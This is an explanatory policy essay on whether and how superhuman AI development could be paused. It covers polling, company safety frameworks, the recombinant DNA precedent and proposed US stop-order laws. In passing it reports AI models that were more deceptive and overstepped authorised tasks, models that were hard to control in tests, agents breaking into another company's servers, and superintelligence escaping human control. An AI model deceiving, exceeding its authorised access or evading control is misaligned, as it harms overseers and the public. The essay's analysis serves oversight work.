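| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 US adults, September 29 to October 5, 2025 | How should "superhuman AI" be developed? | 64% never, or only once it is confirmed safe and controllable; 16% through normal business or as fast as possible |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 US likely voters, June 10–11, 2026 | A ban on AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe, or no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
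| AI Policy Institute | The same voters | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards? | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Just Capital | 1,000 US adults, August 18, 2026 | Support for "pausing or slowing" so that each release gets a more careful evaluation? | 72% support |
| irtafax | Over 2,000 adults each in the US, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain, September 13–15, 2026 | Pause because AI is advanced enough, or continue for its benefits? | 45–51% pause, 31–40% continue |
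| LBC | UK adults, September 2026 | What should happen to the most powerful AI? | 37% pause until safeguards are stronger, 18% stop altogether |

Support for a ban fell from 63% to 21% among the same voters because the alternative changed to standards that would have required guardrails to stop AI from evading human control. Anyone who believes such guardrails work has little reason to want a ban, but Miotti and the developers disagree about whether they can work. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. That proposal is close to the ban that only 21% chose, but the question named smarter-than-human AI and offered no competing policy.

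People's answers also depend on what they are asked to stop. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 30% said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, after reading a description that mentioned "extreme risks" as well as enormous benefits. When YouGov asked 2,051 American adults about AI in general in September 2026, very few wanted to stop it completely, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Most wanted to slow down, but also to develop AI faster than China.

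Polls find much more consistently that people think AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 63% of American adults chose "too quickly", 19% chose "about the right pace" and 16% were not sure. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that in an AP-NORC poll that autumn, 64% chose "too fast" and 27% chose "about right".

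### Whom people trust to decide

Few Americans want companies to have the final say in disputes over safety. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that, of 1,690 adults surveyed in June 2026, 49% said the government should generally have the final say, 16% said the companies should, and 35% were not sure.

Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters in which 61% chose some part of government to oversee AI: 26% chose state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The tech industry was the most popular single option, with 28%, because the poll listed the three parts of government separately.

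People can prefer the government without trusting it. In May 2026, most Americans doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI (CBS News, *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*). In the Bryson Gillette survey, the most popular choices to make decisions about advanced AI were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, followed by the companies building it.

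### Why a poll is not consent

None of the questions above was about accepting a stated chance of extinction in return for stated benefits. The answers reflect attitudes, which can shift with small changes in wording. Many people also lack the information they would need to consent. When Verasight asked whether the government or Anthropic was better placed to judge whether a model was safe, 56% said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion.

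A poll respondent's refusal also has no effect, and respondents have no authority to accept a risk for other people. Even a perfect poll would show only what people accept, and *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* argues that public acceptance is not enough to make a risk ethically acceptable, especially when the risk crosses borders and generations. A majority may be willing to impose a risk on people who were not polled, and the polls here cover at most six rich countries.

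A poll result is not permission for a company to take the risk, but it can be evidence against the company's claim that the public already agrees. In Canada and Britain, 53% would accept their country falling behind in AI if that guaranteed safety, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026). By contrast, nearly half of Trump's voters told Public First that the United States should stay ahead even if it has to take risks. If the American government followed that view, it would be taking those risks on Canadians' behalf too.

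### Private solar geoengineering

The nearest parallel to a company making such a choice for the planet is solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. The usual proposal is to spray fine particles into the stratosphere. Clark (2023) notes that this would not stop the oceans from becoming more acidic and that its effects might differ between regions. So one country could gain from a decision that harmed another.

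In 2022 Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released balloons carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide in Baja California without asking the Mexican government. In January 2023 Mexico announced that it would prohibit such experiments, objecting that the company had given no notice and had no consent from the government or nearby communities. The company moved its launches to the United States, where it sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. The Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about its activities in April 2025. Tennessee and Florida have passed laws against geoengineering.

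Stardust Solutions, an American-Israeli company, has more money and has been more cautious about permission. It raised $60 million in 2025 to develop its own reflective particle and a way to spread it, and says it would deploy the system only if governments asked it to. That is better than acting alone, but a contract with one government would still give no say to people in other countries, who would also be affected.

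Researchers had already proposed a stricter standard in the Oxford Principles for geoengineering, which Wong discusses. The principles call on researchers to notify and consult the people their work affects and, ideally, to obtain their prior informed consent. In 2010 the parties to the UN biodiversity convention also agreed to avoid large-scale geoengineering until it had an adequate scientific basis, but the decision is not binding and the United States is not a party to the convention.

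In each case, a company acted first, and governments then worked out which of their existing powers applied. Mexico could stop launches from its own territory but not from Nevada, just as a British ban would not stop training in California.

The balloons are a weaker parallel to AI in the danger they pose. A few grams of sulphur dioxide have no measurable effect on the climate, and a programme large enough to matter would need many flights that other countries could see. Volcanic eruptions have shown roughly how such particles cool the Earth, and the particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two. Stopping a large programme suddenly could cause rapid warming, but people would still be there to respond. An AI developer, by contrast, can train a dangerous model out of sight in a data centre, and a superintelligence that escaped control might leave nobody able to reverse the decision.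 Governments therefore have less time to improvise a response to AI than they had with the balloons.

### What each view could accept

Taken literally, the objection to imposing risk without consent would require everyone to agree. Häggström would instead accept democratic elections in which AI risk is at the centre of the campaign and voters are well informed, but says that none of this exists at present. Because the risk is to everyone, such elections would have to take place in far more countries than the United States.

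Supporters of a prohibition disagree about whether a vote could ever be enough to lift it. The October 2025 statement, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes, would lift the ban once there was both "broad scientific consensus" on safety and control and "strong public buy-in". Someone who thinks control will always be impossible has no reason to accept even a unanimous vote, because consent does not make a system safer.

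People who want a careful company to lead AI development could accept a national legislature's rules, provided the rules also bind that company's rivals. But Amodei doesn't think Anthropic must stop until there has been a global vote. Bostrom's argument about the benefits could be compatible with a decision by a legislature, a referendum or an assembly, as long as the old and sick are heard.

Critics of a government veto would reject giving one office the power to approve or forbid AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would not require advance permission, but critics who mainly fear abuse of power could accept a decision that several independent bodies make jointly.

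## Whether companies can be relied on to stop themselves

No legislature or international body has decided how much AI risk the world should accept. For now the companies decide, under safety frameworks they write themselves.

### How a safety framework is meant to work

In a safety framework, a company promises to test new models against capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice build a biological weapon, and to have safeguards in place for any model that reaches one. These safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests and security against theft of the model's weights. In the strictest frameworks, the company promises to stop training or delay release until the safeguards are ready.

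The people who would have to keep this promise also interpret it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and one designated member of staff decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether development continues. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. The board and the trust have to approve the decision only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger rivals' systems already pose. The board can also change the policy after consulting the trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

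### How the promises to pause have changed

Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023. In a passage PC Gamer quotes, the company said it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept that commitment but narrowed the security standard for dangerous models, so that they no longer had to be protected against theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, the company released its first model under that standard. Anthropic argued that criminals were more likely to get around a model's filters than to steal it with an employee's help. That may be right, but a standard doesn't constrain a company much if the company can lower it just before having to meet it.

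In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports. The new policy rests on the same reasoning as the case for building AI at all, that careless developers would set the pace if a careful one stopped. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of its rivals from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone. Its remaining promises to delay apply once it has, or is about to have, a model that can largely automate AI research.

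| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| No rival will soon have such a model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every rival at that level can make such an argument | To delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs |
| A close rival cannot make such an argument | Nothing definite, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

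Since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, the situation in the last row seems the most likely, and it is also the most dangerous. Anthropic could fairly reply that a promise it would have broken under pressure would only have given people false confidence.

Anthropic also decides when a model has reached that level. Under its criteria, the level is reached if a model could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at up to five times their cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly the cause. In July the company clarified that a steady pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help. Two months later Amodei described an acceleration, and it is also up to the company to judge whether that amounts to a doubling.

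OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, barred the company from releasing any model it still rated "high" risk after adding safeguards, and from further developing any it still rated "critical". The April 2025 revision still committed OpenAI to halting development at the critical level until it had worked out adequate safeguards. But it also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to announce the change and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

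Google DeepMind wrote in 2024 that it would pause development or release, or take other protective steps, if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready. In 2025 it added that whether it used its own measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. All three companies have therefore made their restraint depend partly on what their rivals do.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also jointly promised not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. Each company sets its own threshold, and nobody can penalise a company for ignoring it. Four more companies joined later, but *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts only twelve that had published a safety framework.

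### What the companies have held back

Companies sometimes hold models back. Reuters reported on September 28, 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Giving up a flagship product in the middle of a race is real restraint, but OpenAI had already trained the model, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later.

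On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next AI model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, though no particular incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, would start in January instead of November. The company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then (Daily Sabah, *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*). *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company was moving more than 100 extra employees to safety and security work, and had found and fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its own systems. The number of flaws suggests that the company needed the time.

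Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when training starts. It also points out that the company had already disclosed, in its October prospectus, a delay of more than a month, and kept selling new models in the meantime. The prospectus makes the delay more believable because, as Tech Trenches accepts, a company that misleads investors risks being sued. But the delay has not yet deprived Anthropic of a product it could have sold. Its decision to hold back Mythos is stronger evidence of restraint, because that model was finished. Amodei says the company probably gave up much of a several-month lead by holding it back.

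When a model advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this wait hopelessly short. He supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations to become critically dangerous. Waiting 14 days at each generation would add only 12 weeks. Waiting 60 to 90 days, as Amodei wants the law to require, would add 12 to 18 months, at least long enough for a substantial research project.

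### The pressure to carry on

Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public on November 19, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering. Its prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. The company also told investors that AI progress might outpace its ability to evaluate and safeguard new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Mowshowitz reads the company's core plan as recursive self-improvement, which the company says it must achieve to keep up with its rivals. On that reading, investors have paid for growth that depends on a process Amodei himself says companies should pursue "very carefully, if at all".

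Anthropic has also promised to buy at least $518 billion of computing power over the coming decade, about 80% of which it cannot cancel, according to reports cited in a Common Dreams essay. Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion. Even the lower figure means Anthropic must pay an average of about $41 billion a year whether or not it trains anything. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, equivalent to about $67 billion a year, so those payments would take more than 60% of it. Most customers pay by usage, and the company warned that slower growth could leave it short of cash, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

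These commitments do not rule out a short pause. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the share sale, by Mowshowitz's count, and it can keep selling its existing models while it postpones the next one. But a serious danger might require a pause of several years, or the withdrawal of a model that customers rely on, and either would be much harder to afford.

The founders hold a special class of shares that gives them largely full control of the company, so impatient investors cannot easily force them to speed up. The founders could slow down if they wanted to, but they too would lose money if the share price fell.

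On November 24 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to control in tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would stop criminals from buying access, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A company could also still use its internal models to build more powerful successors, so withholding a release is weak evidence that it has slowed its research.

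### Embedded evaluators

Outsiders can judge a company's restraint better if they can see inside it. In October 2026 Anthropic gave employee-like access to six people from METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

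This is a clear improvement on a six-day visit after something has gone wrong. It could also answer the complaint that nobody can check Anthropic's delay, if METR's staff can see the training schedule and are allowed to report on it. Amodei calls such evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to supervisors who work inside banks. But a bank supervisor works for an authority that can punish the bank, whereas METR can only publish what it finds. A damning report could frighten customers, investors and staff, which gives the evaluators some power, but a company willing to bear the embarrassment could carry on.

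Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of its risk reports. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and the trust must approve them. The review is compulsory only if the trust asks for it, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The company asks for the reviewers' comments within 30 days but does not have to follow them.

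### The Joint Commitment

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with Trump at the White House. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the text. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and hire an outside auditor to check it again. A committee of independent directors is to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

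The committee could be useful where a chief executive would otherwise judge his own company's safety. But the auditors check whether the controls are "operating as intended", not whether they are sufficient, so a company could pass with weak controls that worked as designed. The signatories also set no risk threshold and did not say when a company must stop.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the measures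 into law.

### Pressure from staff

The companies depend on researchers who could easily find work elsewhere. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, argues that the companies fear their staff will decide they are "the bad guys" and leave. Staff also know things that outsiders do not. Anthropic, for example, shows its complete risk reports to at least 200 employees, though until July 2026 its policy was to show them to all staff with regular clearance.

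Speaking up can put an employee's job at risk. According to Wiblin, OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers in simultaneous meetings and, by their account, gave each a different reason. The company later cited a more serious breach of trust without specifying it, and the Wall Street Journal traced the firings to an investigation of leaks. OpenAI may have had a good reason, but colleagues who cannot tell what the three did wrong may become more cautious about raising concerns.

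The largest collective effort by staff, the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, put little pressure on their employers. Its signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but they neither demanded that their own companies stop nor threatened to leave. Amodei signed it too, as did the OpenAI co-founders John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba, according to Business Today. The letter does suggest that many of the people closest to the work do not expect companies to slow down enough without governments.

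### The pause on recombinant DNA

Scientists have stopped themselves before. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Some feared that they might create a germ that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. These included giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and inserting DNA from animal viruses. Several of the signatories were leaders in the field who were delaying their own work.

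The pause lasted about seven months, and no one is known to have broken it. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules, with stricter containment for more dangerous experiments. They ruled out the riskiest experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the American research, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

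This shows that competing researchers can stop without a law, even when they do not know how large a danger is. But these researchers had much less to lose than an AI company does. They gave up only some of their experiments, for a few months, and had no shareholders or computing contracts. Most worked with public money and wanted to publish, so anyone who broke the pause would have had trouble using the results. An AI company can train a model in secret and profit from it without publishing anything.

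Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique during the pause, and commercial interests grew quickly afterwards. Herbert Boyer, who had signed the letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The next year *Science* reported that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing other laboratories to copy the insulin gene, had used a piece of carrier DNA before the National Institutes of Health had approved it. They destroyed the material and started again. The breach did no known harm, but it happened once the potential rewards were large, even though there were formal rules by then.

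### What would show whether self-restraint works

The best evidence that companies can be relied on to stop themselves would be a company stopping a training run because a model had crossed a preset threshold, while a close rival carried on. Independent evaluators would have to confirm that the work had stopped, and the company could resume only after meeting conditions it had published beforehand. No case so far meets this description: OpenAI held back a release, not a training run, and Anthropic delayed a run at a time it chose itself.

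January 2027 will be a partial test of Anthropic's promises. They will deserve more trust if Anthropic publishes the safety and security goals it set for the delay and METR confirms that the company either met them or waited longer. Without that evidence, outsiders will learn very little from training starting on schedule.

Short of a catastrophe, the clearest evidence of failure would be a company that crossed its own threshold without the required safeguards and kept going, raised the threshold once a model had reached it, or trained models secretly during an announced pause. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause in February 2026 comes close to such evidence. The company said that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals went on, had not yet arisen, so it withdrew the promise before anyone could see whether it would keep it. But it did so because of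 competition, and a promise to pause is of little use if competition leads the company to drop it.

One company's good record would not be enough, either, because its restraint would not protect anyone from a rival that carried on.

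## Enforcement by prior approval and stop orders

A law could bind every developer, so a careful company would not have to trust its rivals to hold back too. Prior approval requires a company to get permission from a public authority before it starts an activity, while stop orders let an authority or court halt an activity that needed no permission to start.

American aviation uses both prior approval and stop orders. A manufacturer has to show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that a new airliner design is safe before selling it, and the FAA can ground the aircraft later. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, the FAA grounded the model for 20 months, until Boeing had fixed the fault. The two methods differ most when nobody knows whether something is safe, because prior approval makes the company wait while a stop-order system lets it continue.

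### What a law has to settle

Most AI rules cover models trained with more than a set number of operations, but as methods improve, a fixed threshold misses a growing number of dangerous models each year. Anthropic has suggested reviewing the threshold annually and eventually switching to tests of capability, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Such tests measure danger more directly, but they can't be run until there is a model to test. Legislators can also exempt companies with low revenue or spending, which spares start-ups but would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

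They must also choose which stage to regulate. Releases are the easiest to police because they happen in public, but a law that covered only releases would miss dangers that arise during testing, as in the Hugging Face break-in, or when a company uses AI for its own research.

An official can order a halt within hours but might use the power to punish one company or spare another. A judge has less reason to do either, but needs more time and usually knows less about AI. Orders that expire quickly limit the damage from a mistaken or malicious halt, but they force the government to prove its case repeatedly. Penalties must be large enough to deter violations. A $1 million fine would equal about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

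### What is already in force

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must assess and reduce that risk. The Next Web reported that since August 2, 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with Anthropic's revenue, 3% would be about $2 billion.

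The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale, but how far that exemption goes is disputed. In the autumn the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the exemption puts such tests outside the Commission's authority. However, the Act requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can be before training ends. The exemption also does not cover tests in real-world conditions. Agents that break into another company's servers are arguably operating in such conditions, though OpenAI never meant to test them there. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission might open formal investigations of both companies that month.

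American states rely on disclosure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that their laws and bills focus on safety frameworks that companies write and publish. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow their frameworks, report serious incidents, and send state officials regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act is similar, and neither law sets up a process for stopping a model.

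In early June 2026 the White House issued an executive order that asked developers for early access to their models, FedScoop reported. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, describes the resulting review as a voluntary programme under the National Security Agency that tests how well models can hack. A company can decline to take part, and the tests may not show whether people could lose control of a model.

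Later that month the government imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The shutdown began on June 12, the government lifted the controls on June 30, and access resumed the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that Anthropic cut off American users too, to avoid breaking the rules. The Cato Institute objected that the administration had given no public explanation. Export controls govern who may receive a technology, so they would not directly stop a company's American staff from training a model in the United States.

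### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would replace this kind of improvisation with a procedure. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in committee. In September, Semafor reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were drafting their own bill, but its text was not yet public.

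The House bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. The Commerce Department could raise this number but not lower it, which seems backwards if dangerous models need less computing each year. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verifier licensed by the department. The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model would pass even if its benefits were only slightly larger than its harms, although Saunders thought so thin a margin too easy to misjudge.

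If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. "Catastrophic" here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use in two stages:

- A provisional order takes effect when the company receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The Secretary needs only a preliminary determination, and can skip advance notice if the risk is too urgent. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, where the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
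- A final order requires a written finding with reasons and lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times but needs a new finding each time.

An order would also cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so a company could not escape it by building a close copy. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and people who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The prison term is probably the stronger deterrent, since $10 million is about 5% of Anthropic's daily revenue.

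This procedure is fast, but an official could abuse it. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. If an unjustified order stopped all of Anthropic's sales for 45 days, the company would lose about $8 billion in revenue. The FRONTIER Act does protect companies by barring all other federal officials, including the president, from restricting a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophe. Officials who wanted to repeat the June suspension would need a different reason, such as espionage.

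The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, submit to outside audits or report incidents. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says this preemption targets laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States would keep laws that apply to everyone, including AI companies.

### Three proposals from Anthropic

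Anthropic has changed its own position twice since June. The framework it proposed that month, summarised in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. The government could block the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe through biological weapons, hacking, loss of control or automated AI research. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. In his essay of the same name, Amodei took the FAA as his model for regulation, but added that tougher rules might be necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material, which he called a threat to humanity and not only to public safety.

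In October the press obtained a draft bill, the AEGIS Act, that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government stop internal use as well as release, but only through a court.

Amodei's November outline goes further, requiring companies to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders to test it. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reports that the government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable, but would have to follow a defined administrative process. Companies could not use a new model to help build its successors for 60 to 90 days, and Freedom Bunker adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block a model that passed certain capability thresholds if its safeguards had not improved to match, according to InfoCom's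 *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

| Proposal | What an order could stop | Who could issue it | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Training, internal use, release | Commerce Secretary | Bars new duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| Anthropic's framework, June | Release | The government, after an outside assessment | None, unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework |
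| AEGIS draft, October | Training, internal use, release | A federal judge in Washington, if the Commerce Secretary asks | Overrides state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| Amodei's outline, November | Training, internal use, release | A regulator | States mostly free to go further |

### The dispute over the AEGIS draft

The draft borrowed its thresholds from California law. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The companies they evaluated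 could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the result.

The Commerce Secretary would then have to persuade a federal district court judge in Washington. According to Wiblin, the government would need to explain specifically how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that no milder restriction would work. The judge would decide the matter afresh, without deferring to the department's expertise. An order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove the whole case again to renew it.

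Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, who thought the draft would leave people less protected than existing law. Calvin objected that the judge would be required to consider how an order might harm the developer, but not the harm of letting the model run. He was angriest about a provision that seemed meant to stop states from suspending a model to protect their own citizens from imminent catastrophe. Wiblin points out that a drafting error left this provision unconnected to the part of the leaked text that overrides state law, but he still thinks it was meant to take that power from the states.

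Wiblin mainly worries that enforcement would depend on one official. If the Commerce Secretary did nothing, California could not act even if its whole government thought a model might kill everyone in the state. Wiblin would prefer to leave the power with the states for now, or at least to let state attorneys general go to the same court. The second idea seems a clear improvement. More officials could raise the alarm, but none would have a veto, because a judge would still have to agree.

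*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by Mowshowitz, reprints a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defending the draft. Cimino said that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse, but that the bar for using it must not be so high that nobody ever does. He said the draft left export controls and other national-security powers in place. He also promised clearer language on preemption, under which states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's capacity to shut down a model.

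Anthropic has good reason to fear abuse, as Wiblin accepts, because the Pentagon had already punished it for refusing a contract. Bullock, who thought the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, said it could make sense to limit these powers if one distrusted the executive branch. A court is a sensible protection against a vindictive official. But the draft also required proof of imminence and a new trial of the evidence every 45 days, and it ruled out deference to experts. These rules would hinder an honest official just as much as a vindictive one.

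Cimino compared the procedure to workplace-safety law, under which the Labor Secretary asks a court to stop imminent dangers. Mowshowitz replied that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI could be permanent, so the government should be able to stop the model first and argue afterwards, with a quick appeal to the courts. That seems best for a risk of extinction, because people can recover from a wrongful halt of a few weeks, even though it could cost billions of dollars. The case for hearing the company first is much stronger when a risk barely meets the 50-death threshold.

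Cimino also pointed out that federal law already overrides state law on nuclear safety. That comparison counts against the AEGIS draft, because the states gave up their say over reactor safety in return for prior approval, in the form of a federal licence that every American reactor needs to operate. The draft would replace their AI safety laws with a stop order that is hard to get.

Amodei told critics that Anthropic could have handled the matter better and blamed its communication. In his November outline, he then asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed, which Mowshowitz notes with approval. Bullock liked the outline too, but told readers to judge the company by its lobbying, which had so far promoted only the AEGIS draft. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Bullock proposing as a test that somebody should write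 the bill Amodei describes and Anthropic should say publicly whether it supports it.

### A research run with a 10% chance of killing everyone

Suppose a company is about to let its best model run AI research with almost no supervision. Its own staff estimate a 10% chance that this will kill everyone within a year. Someone tells the authorities, and the company refuses to wait.

| Law or proposal | Who could stop the run | What they would have to show | For how long |
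|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, but only indirectly, by keeping the company's models out of Europe | That the Act covers work before release, and that the concern is well founded | Until the company complied |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Nobody | | |
| Voluntary US review | Nobody | | |
| Export controls | The US government, but only by cutting off foreign users and staff | A national-security reason | Until it lifted the controls |
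| Anthropic's June framework | Nobody before release | | |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk, first on a preliminary view and then with written reasons | 45 days, then 90 days at a time |
| AEGIS draft | A judge, at the Commerce Secretary's request | An imminent risk, how and when it would cause harm, and that nothing milder would work | 45 days at a time |
| Amodei's November outline | A regulator | An unacceptable risk, or safeguards that lag behind the model's abilities | At least 60 to 90 days for a new model, and otherwise until safeguards caught up |

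Under current law, no American official has a power designed to stop the run. California could fine the company for breaking its own published framework, but a framework with few commitments would be hard to break. A state could also sue for a court order under its general laws.

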